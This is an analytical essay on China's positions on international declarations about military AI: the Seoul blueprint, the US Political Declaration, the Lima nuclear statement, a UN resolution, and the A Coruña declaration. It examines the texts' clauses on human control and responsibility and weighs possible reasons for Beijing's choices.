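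China's desire not to legitimise an American standard is probably the better explanation for its decision to stay out, and reluctance about reporting is a possible second one. Neither can be confirmed without a Chinese account of the decision. The Declaration's text gives little support to the idea that China stayed out to avoid restrictions on its weapons.

### The Declaration since 2024

The number of endorsing states kept rising for some months after the relaunch. It had reached 47 by 22 November, according to Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023). On 19 and 20 March 2024 the State Department hosted the first plenary meeting, with 161 participants from 60 countries. By then 54 states had endorsed the text, according to *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a note by the American law firm Akin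 Gump, so at least six of the countries attending had not endorsed it. The endorsing states planned three working groups, led by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

The Declaration has no secretariat or expiry date. It depends on its members, above all the United States, to organise meetings and recruit new states. The Trump administration has moved away from the kind of diplomacy that produced the Declaration. In 2025 the United States voted against the General Assembly's resolution on LAWS, and in February 2026 neither it nor China endorsed the A Coruña declaration.

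By March 2026 the administration was seeking unconditional military use of AI companies' products. The Pentagon had blacklisted the American company Anthropic for refusing to let the armed forces use its model Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal warfare, according to Citizen Digital's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world*. The Declaration bans neither use and does not regulate what companies may refuse, so this does not clearly breach it. But it makes it harder for Washington to present American practice as the standard of responsibility, and Jiang Bin's criticism that month targeted that weakness. None of these steps formally withdrew the American endorsement.

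## The Seoul blueprint of September 2024

South Korea held the second REAIM summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Britain as co-hosts. China had endorsed the call to action in The Hague nineteen months earlier, but it did not endorse the Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action.

China took part in the summit, which drew 1,952 participants from 96 countries. Its delegation joined the ministerial meeting on the second day, according to the Korea Herald report *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (Daum, 2024). Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) also brought Chinese experts to Seoul. They ran a session on the risks of military AI with speakers from the American company Anthropic, Peking University and the UN's disarmament research institute (CISS, 2024).

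### What the twenty clauses cover

The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) is a non-binding text of 20 clauses in three parts, which cover the effects of AI on international peace and security, responsible use by armed forces, and future governance. It is addressed to companies, universities and civil society as well as states.

In the first part, the endorsing states recognise that AI can make attacks more precise, help protect civilians and help verify arms control agreements. They also recognise that it can contribute to arms races, miscalculation and escalation, and lower the threshold for conflict. They single out five uses for particular attention: AI-enabled weapons, programs that support decisions in combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. The Blueprint is broader than China's 2021 control clause, which covers only weapon systems.

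Another clause in this part calls for "robust control and security measures" to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI, without undermining fair access to AI outside the military domain. It does not define "irresponsible actors" or specify who would decide which actors are irresponsible.

Most of the second part says that a responsible army should have national strategies and policies, comply with international law, and keep its systems reliable. The third part covers help for developing countries, rules for data, and the need for an open discussion that reflects different security concerns. Two clauses reassure states that worry about being slowed down. The second part says that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation, and the third calls for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic" approach to governance.

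### Human involvement and responsibility

Clause 9 lists six principles. The most categorical is that humans remain responsible and accountable for the use and effects of military AI, and that "responsibility and accountability can never be transferred to machines". The signatories in The Hague had promised only to "work to ensure" that humans remain responsible. The Seoul wording is very close to China's principle that the human is "the final subject of responsibility", so it gave Beijing no reason to withhold its endorsement.

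The principle on control is looser. Armed forces need to maintain "appropriate human involvement" when they develop, deploy and use AI, including "appropriate measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force". Such a measure could be a training course, a rule that an officer approves each strike, or an abort link on a loitering munition, and each state decides which is appropriate. The Blueprint has no equivalent of China's demand for suspension at any time, so an army that fielded a drone nobody could recall would not clearly be departing from it.

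Clause 9 covers software that recommends targets. An officer whose program lists fifty houses to attack should be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust" its output, which would mean knowing why each house is on the list. Many AI systems cannot explain this, and the clause goes on to say that work on explainability needs to continue. Its demand is still more specific than anything China's 2021 paper says about the same situation.

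Clause 9 also requires AI applications to be "ethical and human-centric" but doesn't explain either word. Chinese diplomats were familiar with this vocabulary from the English versions of their own people-centered principle.

### Half a clause on nuclear weapons

Clause 5 is mostly about keeping AI from spreading weapons of mass destruction and hindering disarmament. In its second half, states call it "especially crucial" that people control and take part in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. They add that this is without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, presumably to accommodate governments that object to any text on the proper use of such weapons.

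The wording covers more than a person's decision to launch. "Informing" could cover software that analyses satellite data to warn of an incoming missile, and "executing" covers the steps between an order and a launch. The United States had dropped nearly the same sentence from its Political Declaration in November 2023, and the hosts in Seoul brought it back.

Fortune ran an AFP report on the summit as *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The site Space War ran the same report as *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024), a headline that mentions neither a refusal nor a ban. The trade publication Computing used a headline similar to Fortune's, *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons*, although its article mentions other principles.

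The Fortune headline is wrong about the agreement. The Blueprint bans nothing, and only half of one of its twenty clauses concerns human control of nuclear weapons. AFP's report correctly says that the text is not legally binding, but it shortens the nuclear sentence to "all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment", omitting the words that limit the principle to actions critical to a decision. "Refuses" is also stronger than the evidence, since no Chinese official is known to have publicly rejected the text. China did not endorse the Blueprint, which covers many subjects, but two months later its president affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

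### How far it went beyond the call to action

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that the first summit had been about shared understanding and "now we are getting more towards action". He said the new text set out what kind of risk assessments states should make, conditions such as human control, and ways to build confidence (Lee, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*). RSIS (2025), a Singapore research school, also called the Blueprint a step up from the call to action and singled out its points on nuclear weapons, legal reviews of weapons and data governance.

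The Blueprint does not prescribe a risk assessment. In it, states commit to discuss testing protocols, national oversight, continuous monitoring and training. They "encourage" legal reviews and acknowledge that data needs more discussion. All three clauses that begin with "commit" concern further dialogue or cooperation. Under the Political Declaration, by contrast, endorsing states promise to implement its measures and publish information about them.

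In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*, South Korea's foreign minister, Cho (2024), called the Blueprint "our foundation" and said the next task was to translate principles into concrete actions. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN's disarmament research institute described it to Reuters as "an incremental step forward". Seventeen months later, REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), drafted in A Coruña, still stated that "the time has come to take steps towards operationalization".

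### Who endorsed it

*Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the number of supporting states as 61. Reuters reported about 60, and that China was among roughly 30 governments that sent a representative but did not back the text. The Japan Times (2024) wrote that more than a third of the 96 countries had refused. The figures for countries that did not endorse the text probably differ because the reports counted different groups. The ministry mentions government representatives from over 90 states at the ministerial meeting, which leaves about 30 that did not endorse, while subtracting 61 from 96 leaves 35.

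The Japan Times also mistakenly named Russia among the participants that refused. The organisers had not invited Russia, as DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) reports.

Four nuclear-armed states, the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan, endorsed the Blueprint, including its sentence on nuclear weapons. Other endorsers included Germany, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and Ukraine. India and Israel attended without endorsing it, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024). Neither had endorsed the call to action in The Hague. China had endorsed that call, so its decision not to endorse the Blueprint was a change of course.

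### What Chinese officials said

Ma Shengkun, the arms control official who had previewed the themes of the 2021 paper at Tsinghua, led the Chinese delegation. He told the summit that the military use of AI had significant implications for peace and security. He said all countries, especially the major powers, should be prudent and responsible, respect the security concerns of others, avoid misperception and miscalculation, and prevent an arms race. He also encouraged them to assess risks, train personnel and manage systems according to their grade. This account, from a Xinhua report carried by Global Times as *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), does not mention the Blueprint. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reports that China also pointed to its own Global AI Governance Initiative at the ministerial meeting.

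Ma's speech differs most from the Blueprint in asking armies to respect others' security concerns when they use the technology. In the Blueprint, states acknowledge only that they have "varying security concerns". An American drone swarm near the Chinese coast, for example, might comply with every clause agreed in Seoul and still disregard China's concerns.

On 11 September, the broadcaster Dragon TV asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning for details of the summit. She answered, without mentioning the Blueprint, that China's delegation had gone "upon invitation" and had explained five Chinese principles: a prudent and responsible attitude, AI for good, a people-centered approach, agile governance (rules that governments can adapt quickly as the technology changes) and multilateralism. She said other parties had recognised the principles well and China would remain "open and constructive".

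The transcript in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024) shows no question about China's decision not to endorse the blueprint. Reuters and AFP had both reported the day before that China stayed out, but they asked Mao about European investors, floods in Vietnam and American tariffs. Fox News (2024) said she was "pressed for details of the summit", but the question was a friendly one from a Chinese broadcaster. The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately answer AFP's request for comment.

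Global Times acknowledged China's decision not to endorse the blueprint only by complaining that Reuters and other foreign media had "hyped" it. The newspaper did not deny the report or explain the decision.

China does not appear to have published a later official explanation in Chinese either. Its 2025 submission to the UN on military AI repeated the five principles in the Chinese original and explained each one, but did not mention the Blueprint or the summit. With these explanations, the principles can be compared with the text China had declined to endorse.

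| Principle | What China wrote under it in 2025 | Nearest provisions of the Blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Prudence and responsibility | Major countries should not use AI to seek absolute military advantage or harm others' reasonable security interests; they should avoid miscalculation and prevent arms races | Arms races and miscalculation as recognised risks; nothing on military advantage |
| A people-centered approach | Humans bear final responsibility, people control the relevant weapon systems, and states respect human dignity and rights | Human responsibility; "appropriate human involvement"; human rights law |
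| AI for good | Military AI should help keep the peace, comply with humanitarian law and reduce collateral casualties | AI that does not undermine peace; compliance with humanitarian law; protection of civilians |
| Agile governance | Early assessment of risks, training, and less proliferation without hindering innovation | Flexible governance; training; control measures; no hampering of research |
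| Multilateralism | The UN plays its due role; a framework with universal participation and broad consensus | "Open and inclusive" discussion; UN bodies in a list of several initiatives |

Mao did not mention human control, which the 2025 submission places under the people-centered principle.

The Blueprint includes most of what China wanted in some form. The two clear omissions are a renunciation of absolute military advantage and a leading role for the UN. Tan Jian had asked for both in The Hague, but China endorsed the call to action there without them. Any explanation of why China did not endorse the Blueprint must therefore identify what was different in September 2024.

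### The nuclear sentence as a reason

The sentence on nuclear weapons was new, so it is an obvious possible reason for China's decision not to endorse the blueprint. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) treated the decision as one about nuclear weapons. Tong Zhao, a Carnegie scholar, told the South China Morning Post that committing to the principle might bring more pressure on China to be transparent about its nuclear weapons and their command systems. APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry 'Impedes' Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* reproduces his comments.

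Zhao also said that China's nuclear policy experts largely supported keeping AI out of decisions to authorise nuclear use, and that it was hard to tell whether this sentence was the main reason China did not endorse the Blueprint. The Blueprint does not require states to report on their command systems, so any pressure for transparency would have been informal. China accepted a similar risk in November, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Sullivan, 2026, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*).

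That later statement weakens the nuclear explanation without ruling it out. The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Seoul sentence also covers the actions that inform and carry out that decision. A government that used AI in its early-warning system, or wanted to, could accept the narrower wording but not the broader one. China may also have preferred to offer the concession directly to Washington rather than give it away at a summit, though no Chinese source says so.

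The nuclear sentence explains little about why other governments did not endorse the Blueprint, since most of them have no nuclear weapons. India has them and Israel almost certainly does, but neither had endorsed the call to action, which had no such sentence. Some non-nuclear states might have disliked the sentence because it treats the use of nuclear weapons as a sovereign decision, but none is on record as saying this about the Blueprint.

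### Were the commitments too specific?

Zhao gave a broader explanation in the same interview, saying he thought China was willing to join the talks but very wary of "specific commitments that might tie its hands". He added that the Blueprint included many general commitments on military AI that China was not ready to make. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Fox News that China sees such agreements as attempts to limit its ability to gain a military edge from AI.

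This fits the order of events, since China endorsed the vaguer text and then did not endorse the firmer one. It would also fit India and Israel, which might not want even a modest text to limit their choices. Persi Paoli's warning that many countries will not engage if rules come "too fast, too soon" is also consistent with it.

The Blueprint's loose terms make it hard to explain why China did not endorse it. The text does not ban any weapon, set any test or require any report, and one clause protects research and development. China was already demanding more of other states on control of weapons than it would have accepted by endorsing the Blueprint. The few provisions that might have caused discomfort are the one on explaining and tracing AI outputs and the list of measures for further discussion, which includes oversight and "comprehensive verification, validation and accreditation". That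 last phrase refers to engineers' checks on a system, not foreign inspection. A cautious ministry could still have objected more to where the text might lead than to the text itself, and Cho's promise of implementation measures would have confirmed its concern.

### The hosts and the forum

Zhao also suggested that Beijing might not want to support a mostly Western-led event, organised by an American ally, or a proposition that Russia opposed. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada says that China prefers UN frameworks to agreements it sees as dominated by the West. It cites a resolution on AI capacity-building that China introduced in the General Assembly that summer.

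The first summit had also taken place outside the UN and without Russia, with an American ally, the Netherlands, as host, and China had endorsed the result. Kenya and Singapore joined the hosts in 2024, which made the summit somewhat less Western, although Britain joined too.

The UN offered an alternative that had not existed at the time of the Hague summit. Kenya's defence minister told the Seoul summit that her country was working with the Netherlands and South Korea on the first UN resolution on responsible AI in the military domain, and South Korean officials planned to raise the matter in the General Assembly in October. China could therefore decline the Blueprint and take up the same subject a few weeks later in its preferred forum, where it had a say in the wording and a recorded vote. Every other government that stayed out had the same option. This made it easier not to endorse the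 Blueprint, but it is not a reason for objecting to the text.

### American rules in clause 19

In clause 19, states "acknowledge developments" in a list of initiatives on military AI, including the REAIM summits, the GGE, two UN disarmament bodies and the US-led Political Declaration. The list does not include China's Global AI Governance Initiative, although the Initiative has a sentence on military AI and Chinese officials had been promoting it for almost a year. The states add that the listed initiatives should be "synergistic and complementary".

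A state that endorsed the Blueprint would therefore have acknowledged the Declaration as part of a common effort, alongside UN bodies. China had not endorsed the Declaration and probably did not want to give it standing as an international norm. This problem had hardly arisen in The Hague, because Washington presented the Declaration on the summit's last day. According to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, South Korean officials said that the Blueprint covered much of the same ground as the Declaration. This may have reassured American allies, but not Beijing.

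The clause on "irresponsible actors" could have added to the difficulty. Washington justifies its chip controls as a way to keep advanced AI from the Chinese armed forces, so a general endorsement of control measures would have been useful to it. The blueprint protects access to AI only in non-military domains, while China objects to "man-made barriers" in science and technology generally. Zhao said that China was interested in delaying its participation in international rules to protest against the chip controls. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at the Tsinghua centre that had sent experts to Seoul, found it hard to imagine Beijing cooperating closely with Washington on governance under American restrictions, according to The Star's *Why US should adopt ‘Chinese approach’ in AI* (2025).

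Protest against the chip controls cannot be the whole explanation, because China endorsed the call to action when the first version was already in force and agreed to the nuclear statement with Biden under the stricter version. The mention of the Declaration in clause 19 fits the record better, because it was new and China had earlier decided to stay out of the Declaration. However, no Chinese official is known to have complained about the clause, and an acknowledgement is a small concession for a government that otherwise likes a text. The clause also does little to explain the absence of Israel, a close partner of the United States that had already declined the call to action, or of the many governments the press did not name.

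## Human control of nuclear weapons in talks between China and the United States

Before Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, American experts thought a statement on keeping AI away from nuclear launches would be the easiest agreement for the two presidents to reach. Former State Department official Joe Wang told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to it. The two governments took another year to agree, and their sentence was narrower than the one in the Seoul blueprint, which also covers the actions that inform and carry out a nuclear decision.

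### From a reported ban to talks in Geneva

Days before the 2023 meeting, the South China Morning Post cited unnamed sources who said the presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads. Breaking Defense saw no sign that either government would accept a binding restriction, and noted that American law arguably prevents a president from promising one without Congress. Matt Murray, the US ambassador to APEC, the Asia-Pacific forum whose summit brought the leaders together, did not expect any agreement on AI.

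Afterwards, Biden said only that experts from both countries would meet to discuss the risks and safety of AI. Neither his remarks nor the White House summary connected these talks with nuclear weapons. In the same week, the United States had relaunched its Political Declaration without its earlier sentence on nuclear weapons. A nuclear pledge from Xi would therefore have gone further than what the United States was asking of states that endorsed the declaration.

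Chinese and American experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two governments issued no joint statement, and the talks produced no public commitment on nuclear weapons.

That September, GZERO Media reported that the White House had disclosed that China had refused to commit to leaving nuclear decisions to humans. It quoted Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's director of technology, who had said in the summer that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon" and that all countries should agree to this. In the quoted remarks, he described the American position but not what Chinese negotiators said. China does not appear to have published its own account, so the evidence of a refusal comes from the American side.

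Experts told GZERO that China had signalled at the UN that nuclear weapons should never be used and that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but had avoided direct official statements on human control of nuclear weapons. China's refusal to make a public promise does not necessarily mean that it wants to let AI decide.

### The Lima statement and its two readouts

Biden and Xi met again at the APEC summit in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In a briefing transcript kept by the American Presidency Project, the White House said the two countries had never made this statement before and called it important for "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine". GZERO's *China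 says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) described the statement as the end of months of reported Chinese resistance.

The presidents did not sign a joint document. Each government published its own summary of the meeting, called a readout, and Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) sets the two side by side. According to an agency report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the Chinese readout echoed the nuclear point, so the commitment does not depend on the American account alone. China's Foreign Ministry did not immediately answer a request for comment.

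The readouts differ more in emphasis. American officials presented the sentence on nuclear weapons as one of the main results of the meeting. The Chinese text begins with Xi's review of four years of relations and the guiding principles he said the two sides had worked out.

The paragraph in the American readout resembles earlier language from both governments. Right after the sentence on nuclear weapons, the leaders stress the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which is close to what China had been asking of major countries since 2021. The phrase "maintain human control" was already in the commitment that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022.

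The sentence about nuclear weapons does not mention AI, although it appears in a paragraph about AI. Taken literally, it would also rule out a simple automatic trigger that launched missiles when sensors detected an explosion.

### What "the decision to use" leaves out

Suppose satellites detect bright flashes, and a program reports that ten missiles will land in 25 minutes. A second program recommends which enemy bases to strike in return. Officers need ten minutes to brief the head of state, and the launch crews need the order at least five minutes before impact, which leaves the head of state at most ten minutes to decide.

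If warning software mistakes sunlight on clouds for missiles but a person still decides whether to launch, the state has kept the Lima commitment. The wording covers neither that software nor the software that picks the targets. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association describes a similar danger, in which false or corrupted data in a command system leads to a hasty launch decision. China says it would never use nuclear weapons first, so its leaders would be deciding after an attack or a warning of one, and the quality of that warning would matter a great deal to them.

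The two governments also did not define "human control". A president who studies the evidence for ten minutes and one who approves a recommendation after ten seconds have both made a decision. It is less clear who decides when a leader switches on a system that will retaliate automatically if the capital is destroyed. One could argue that the leader decided in advance, or that the machine decides when it determines that the capital is gone.

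The readout has no provision for checking compliance either. It includes no commitment by either government to describe its command systems, notify the other of changes or admit inspectors. Inspection would be difficult even between friendly states, because the software that supports nuclear decisions is among the most secret a government owns. The statement's practical value is that either government can now cite what the other said.

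### What Lima shows about Seoul

The Lima statement shows that Beijing was willing to endorse a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, so a refusal to endorse any such sentence does not explain China's absence from the Seoul blueprint two months earlier. It is unclear whether the obstacle in Seoul was the summit or the wording, because both were different in Lima. There, China dealt with one government and accepted a shorter sentence, without a longer text attached.

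The forum is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the White House's account is accurate, American officials had already tried and failed to get this commitment from China that summer, separately from the Seoul summit.

There is better evidence that the breadth of the sentence mattered. The United States had endorsed the broader sentence in Seoul and had no obvious reason to ask for less in November. If China had objected only to the forum, American negotiators could have brought the Seoul sentence to Lima unchanged, so China probably wanted the narrower version. The evidence is indirect, and the wording may be narrower only because leaders' readouts are short or because the drafters wanted a sentence the public would understand.

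Even if China objected to the broad sentence, it may have declined the Blueprint for another reason. The Lima statement does not show what China thought of the other clauses.

### The 2025 resolution on nuclear command systems

On 1 December 2025, a year after Lima, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The resolution demands that "human control and oversight" be maintained over these systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. This wording is broader than Lima's, and China says the UN is the forum it prefers.

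The table applies the three texts to the steps of a nuclear launch.

| Step | Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Lima statement, November 2024 | General Assembly resolution, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software warns of an attack | Covered, if critical to "informing" the decision | Not covered | Covered, if warning counts as part of command and control |
| A program recommends targets | Covered on the same condition | Not covered | Probably covered |
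| A leader decides | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The order reaches the launch crews | Covered as "executing" | Not covered | Covered as communications |
| Outsiders check compliance | No provision | No provision | No provision in the demand itself |

The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) names the nine states that voted against: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. China is not among them, but the summary does not name the states that abstained, so it is unclear whether China abstained or voted in favour. China does not appear to have published an explanation of its vote.

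Six of the nine nuclear-armed states opposed the resolution, while China, India and Pakistan did not. Britain, France and the United States had themselves promised human control in 2022, so their votes against the resolution do not make China a stronger supporter of it than they are. A government can support the principle without wanting the General Assembly to make demands about its nuclear command systems. Klare links the American vote to Washington's wider resistance to international controls on AI. On the same day, the United States voted against the Assembly's general resolution on military AI, which its delegation had said risked leading to "a global governance regime".

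If China voted in favour, it accepted in the UN a sentence at least as broad as the one it had declined in Seoul, and the forum would then explain its refusal in Seoul better than the broad wording would. An abstention could mean that China objects to broad wording, or that it dislikes the word "demands".

### The dialogue on AI since September 2026

China and the Trump administration opened their own talks on AI in September 2026. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry said the first dialogue took place within the two countries' economic and trade consultations. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. Both are economic officials, so the talks were not an obvious place to discuss nuclear command.

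*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of the dialogue after Xi's state visit to Washington later that month. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both said it was for exchanging views on "risks and benefits", and that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Neither description mentions human control or nuclear weapons.

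The channel could still be useful in a nuclear emergency. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. He was talking about companies, whereas an error inside a nuclear command system would be a military secret that a government would have to decide to reveal.

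Human control became part of the dialogue's public agenda on 10 November, when Bessent said in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he mentioned this together with testing advanced models before their release. This suggests he meant AI in general rather than weapons.

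Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is the language of the Global AI Governance Initiative, and the article does not connect it to armed forces.

Bessent gave a more specific account the next day on the American business channel CNBC. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Both versions would cover a nuclear launch. The first would also cover an officer's use of a program that lists houses to bomb. The second might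 not, and it would probably not cover a single loitering munition that chooses which tank to attack.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how it would work or be monitored. Trump spoke of "some joint guardrails" without giving details. The Lima sentence was narrower, but both governments published it. The evidence for the Shenzhen agreement on military decisions is one American official's account, which Xi's reported remark about AI only partly supports.

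Nuclear weapons came up separately in Shenzhen, where the leaders of China, the United States and Russia met and issued a joint statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, according to WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*. The sentences quoted from the statement do not mention AI, but that dialogue would be a more natural place to extend the Lima commitment to warning systems than one run by economic officials.

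United Daily News reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published an outcome.

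## The A Coruña summit of February 2026

Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, nine months before Xi and Trump talked in Shenzhen. The Netherlands and South Korea were co-hosts. According to CISS's *Xiao Qian Invited to Attend the Third REAIM Summit* (2026), 85 governments sent delegations. On the second day, 35 of them endorsed the summit's declaration, "Pathways to Action". According to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), it was the first REAIM text that neither China nor the United States supported.

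Some governments joined later. RSIS counted 40 governments by 26 February. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, listed 45 by July, still well below the 61 states that supported the Seoul blueprint. Of the 45, 28 are European, and only Britain, France and Pakistan have nuclear weapons.

### What the declaration asks of armies

The REAIM (2026) text has seven introductory paragraphs and 21 paragraphs of recommendations, which the endorsing states "invite all stakeholders", including companies and universities, to follow. This wording is weaker than the Political Declaration's, under which states "will" implement its measures, but much of the advice is more practical than the Blueprint's.

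Armies should test each system for defined uses, as the Political Declaration also recommends, and include testing requirements in their rules for buying weapons. Operators and commanders should go through a familiarisation phase before using a system in operations, and military personnel should take part in developing and testing it.

The recommendations on command aim for clear chains of command that make individuals responsible for operations. Under these recommendations, states should consider digital forensics, documentation and reviews after an operation. If a loitering munition hit a tractor instead of a tank, investigators could then check what its software had identified the tractor as and who had ordered the launch. China's 2021 paper gives no such detail about accountability.

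### Human judgment instead of human control

The declaration does not contain the phrase "human control". It mentions "loss of control" as a risk and "command and control" as a matter of military organisation. The earlier Seoul blueprint mentioned human control over the use of force.

Spain, the host, wrote in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *FAQS* that the summit should establish "a human-centred approach, always maintaining human responsibility and control", especially in decisions on the use of force. This wording is close to China's own, but the summit's final text contains neither "human-centred" nor "human control". It is unclear whether Spain proposed these words in the negotiations, or who might have objected to them.

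The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI in military* carries a Reuters report that correctly refers to human responsibility, but the summary above it, labelled as AI-generated, wrongly describes the agreement as "emphasising human control over AI weapons".

Paragraph 12 comes closest to a rule on control. Programs that help commanders make decisions "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The degree of human involvement should suit the operational context, the system's function and technical characteristics, the users' training and fatigue, and the risks and benefits.

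If a program gives an officer a list of fifty houses to attack at the end of a twelve-hour shift, the army should take into account that the tired officer may approve every house without checking. It could send fewer houses at a time or ask a second officer to look at them.

The declaration is less demanding about the anti-ship missile without a data link. As under the Political Declaration, a navy could field the missile after tests, a legal review and crew training. The navy could also argue that the missile is harder to detect without a link, and that this justifies less human involvement during the flight. The declaration does not require a way to stop the missile, whereas China's wording does on a strict reading. The declaration is therefore stricter than China's wording on software that recommends targets, which China's control clause probably does not cover, but less strict on weapons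 that select their own targets.

The declaration and China's principles take nearly the same position on responsibility. The declaration places legal and ethical responsibility on "States and individuals (rather than machines and algorithms)", while China's principle is that human beings are ultimately responsible. The declaration is somewhat clearer because it specifies that both a government and a particular person can be held responsible.

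### Li Chijiang's statement

Li Chijiang, a deputy director-general of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led China's delegation. According to the English version of the department's readout published by Geopolitechs, Li presented China's concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence" and explained it through the same five principles that Mao Ning had listed after Seoul. China had already used the Chinese phrase, 以人为本的军事人工智能, in its 2025 submission to the UN.

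Li said that all countries should ensure that relevant weapon systems "always remain under human control". China's Ministry of National Defense had used the same formula in 2023, and it is stronger than the one in the 2025 submission. Li's exact wording is a little uncertain because it is known from a translation. Xinhua's Chinese report of the speech, as relayed in *大陸代表：不與其他國家開展AI軍備競賽* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, leaves out the sentence on weapons.

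In the new part of the speech, Li said China would advance "military intelligentization" (军事智能化), the Chinese term for bringing AI into all parts of the armed forces, from weapons and command to logistics. He said this would follow global military trends, China's security needs and the requirements of building its forces. China would not engage in an AI arms race and would be transparent about its policy. He also said that China was already using military AI in peacekeeping and humanitarian assistance, with positive results.

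The pledge not to race is hard to test. In an arms race, each side arms because the other does, and Li said global military trends would help guide China's programme. If the United States bought ten thousand autonomous drones and China bought as many in response, Beijing could say it was following a global trend, while Washington would probably call it racing. Li gave no numbers, weapon types or limit that would settle the question. Chinese officials have long made a similar promise about nuclear weapons.

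Li's promise of transparency is also narrower than it may sound in English. The Chinese report has 政策透明, "policy transparency", which covers what a government intends but not what it has built. China treats its nuclear forces similarly, publishing its policy of no first use but not the number of its warheads. Its papers on military AI already provide some such transparency. The declaration invites states to go further and share information on oversight arrangements and on how they review weapons, "where consistent with national security". That condition would have allowed China to withhold almost anything, so the clause can hardly have been a serious obstacle.

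Other governments can still quote Li's statement as a public promise about China's own forces, although Li is a diplomat and his ministry does not command those forces.

### A journalist's account of China's reasons

Neither the readout nor the Xinhua report gives a reason why China did not endorse the declaration. The website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has an English list of the arms control department's activities, which runs to March 2026 but has no entry for the summit. No Chinese official appears to have explained the decision in public.

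The most detailed Chinese explanation comes from Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's committee in the capital. Geopolitechs summarises the article. Jin gives three main reasons for China's decision:

- Principles such as "responsible use" are vague.
- The declaration has no mechanism to offset the advantage of countries that adopted military AI early, so it could entrench Western dominance and restrict developing countries.
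- China is catching up quickly and needs room to develop and deploy its own systems without "unreasonable rules".

Jin adds that some provisions might contain ideological bias, but the summary does not identify them. Jin also names obstacles that China and the United States share, namely that both fear rivals would break unverifiable rules and consider the declaration incomplete and of little practical force.

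These reasons partly conflict, because a declaration too vague to have any force can't restrict China's weapons development much. Both could hold if China fears that a Western government could use the vague wording to accuse it of irresponsible conduct without having to show which rule it had broken. But a government could make that accusation whether or not China endorses the text.

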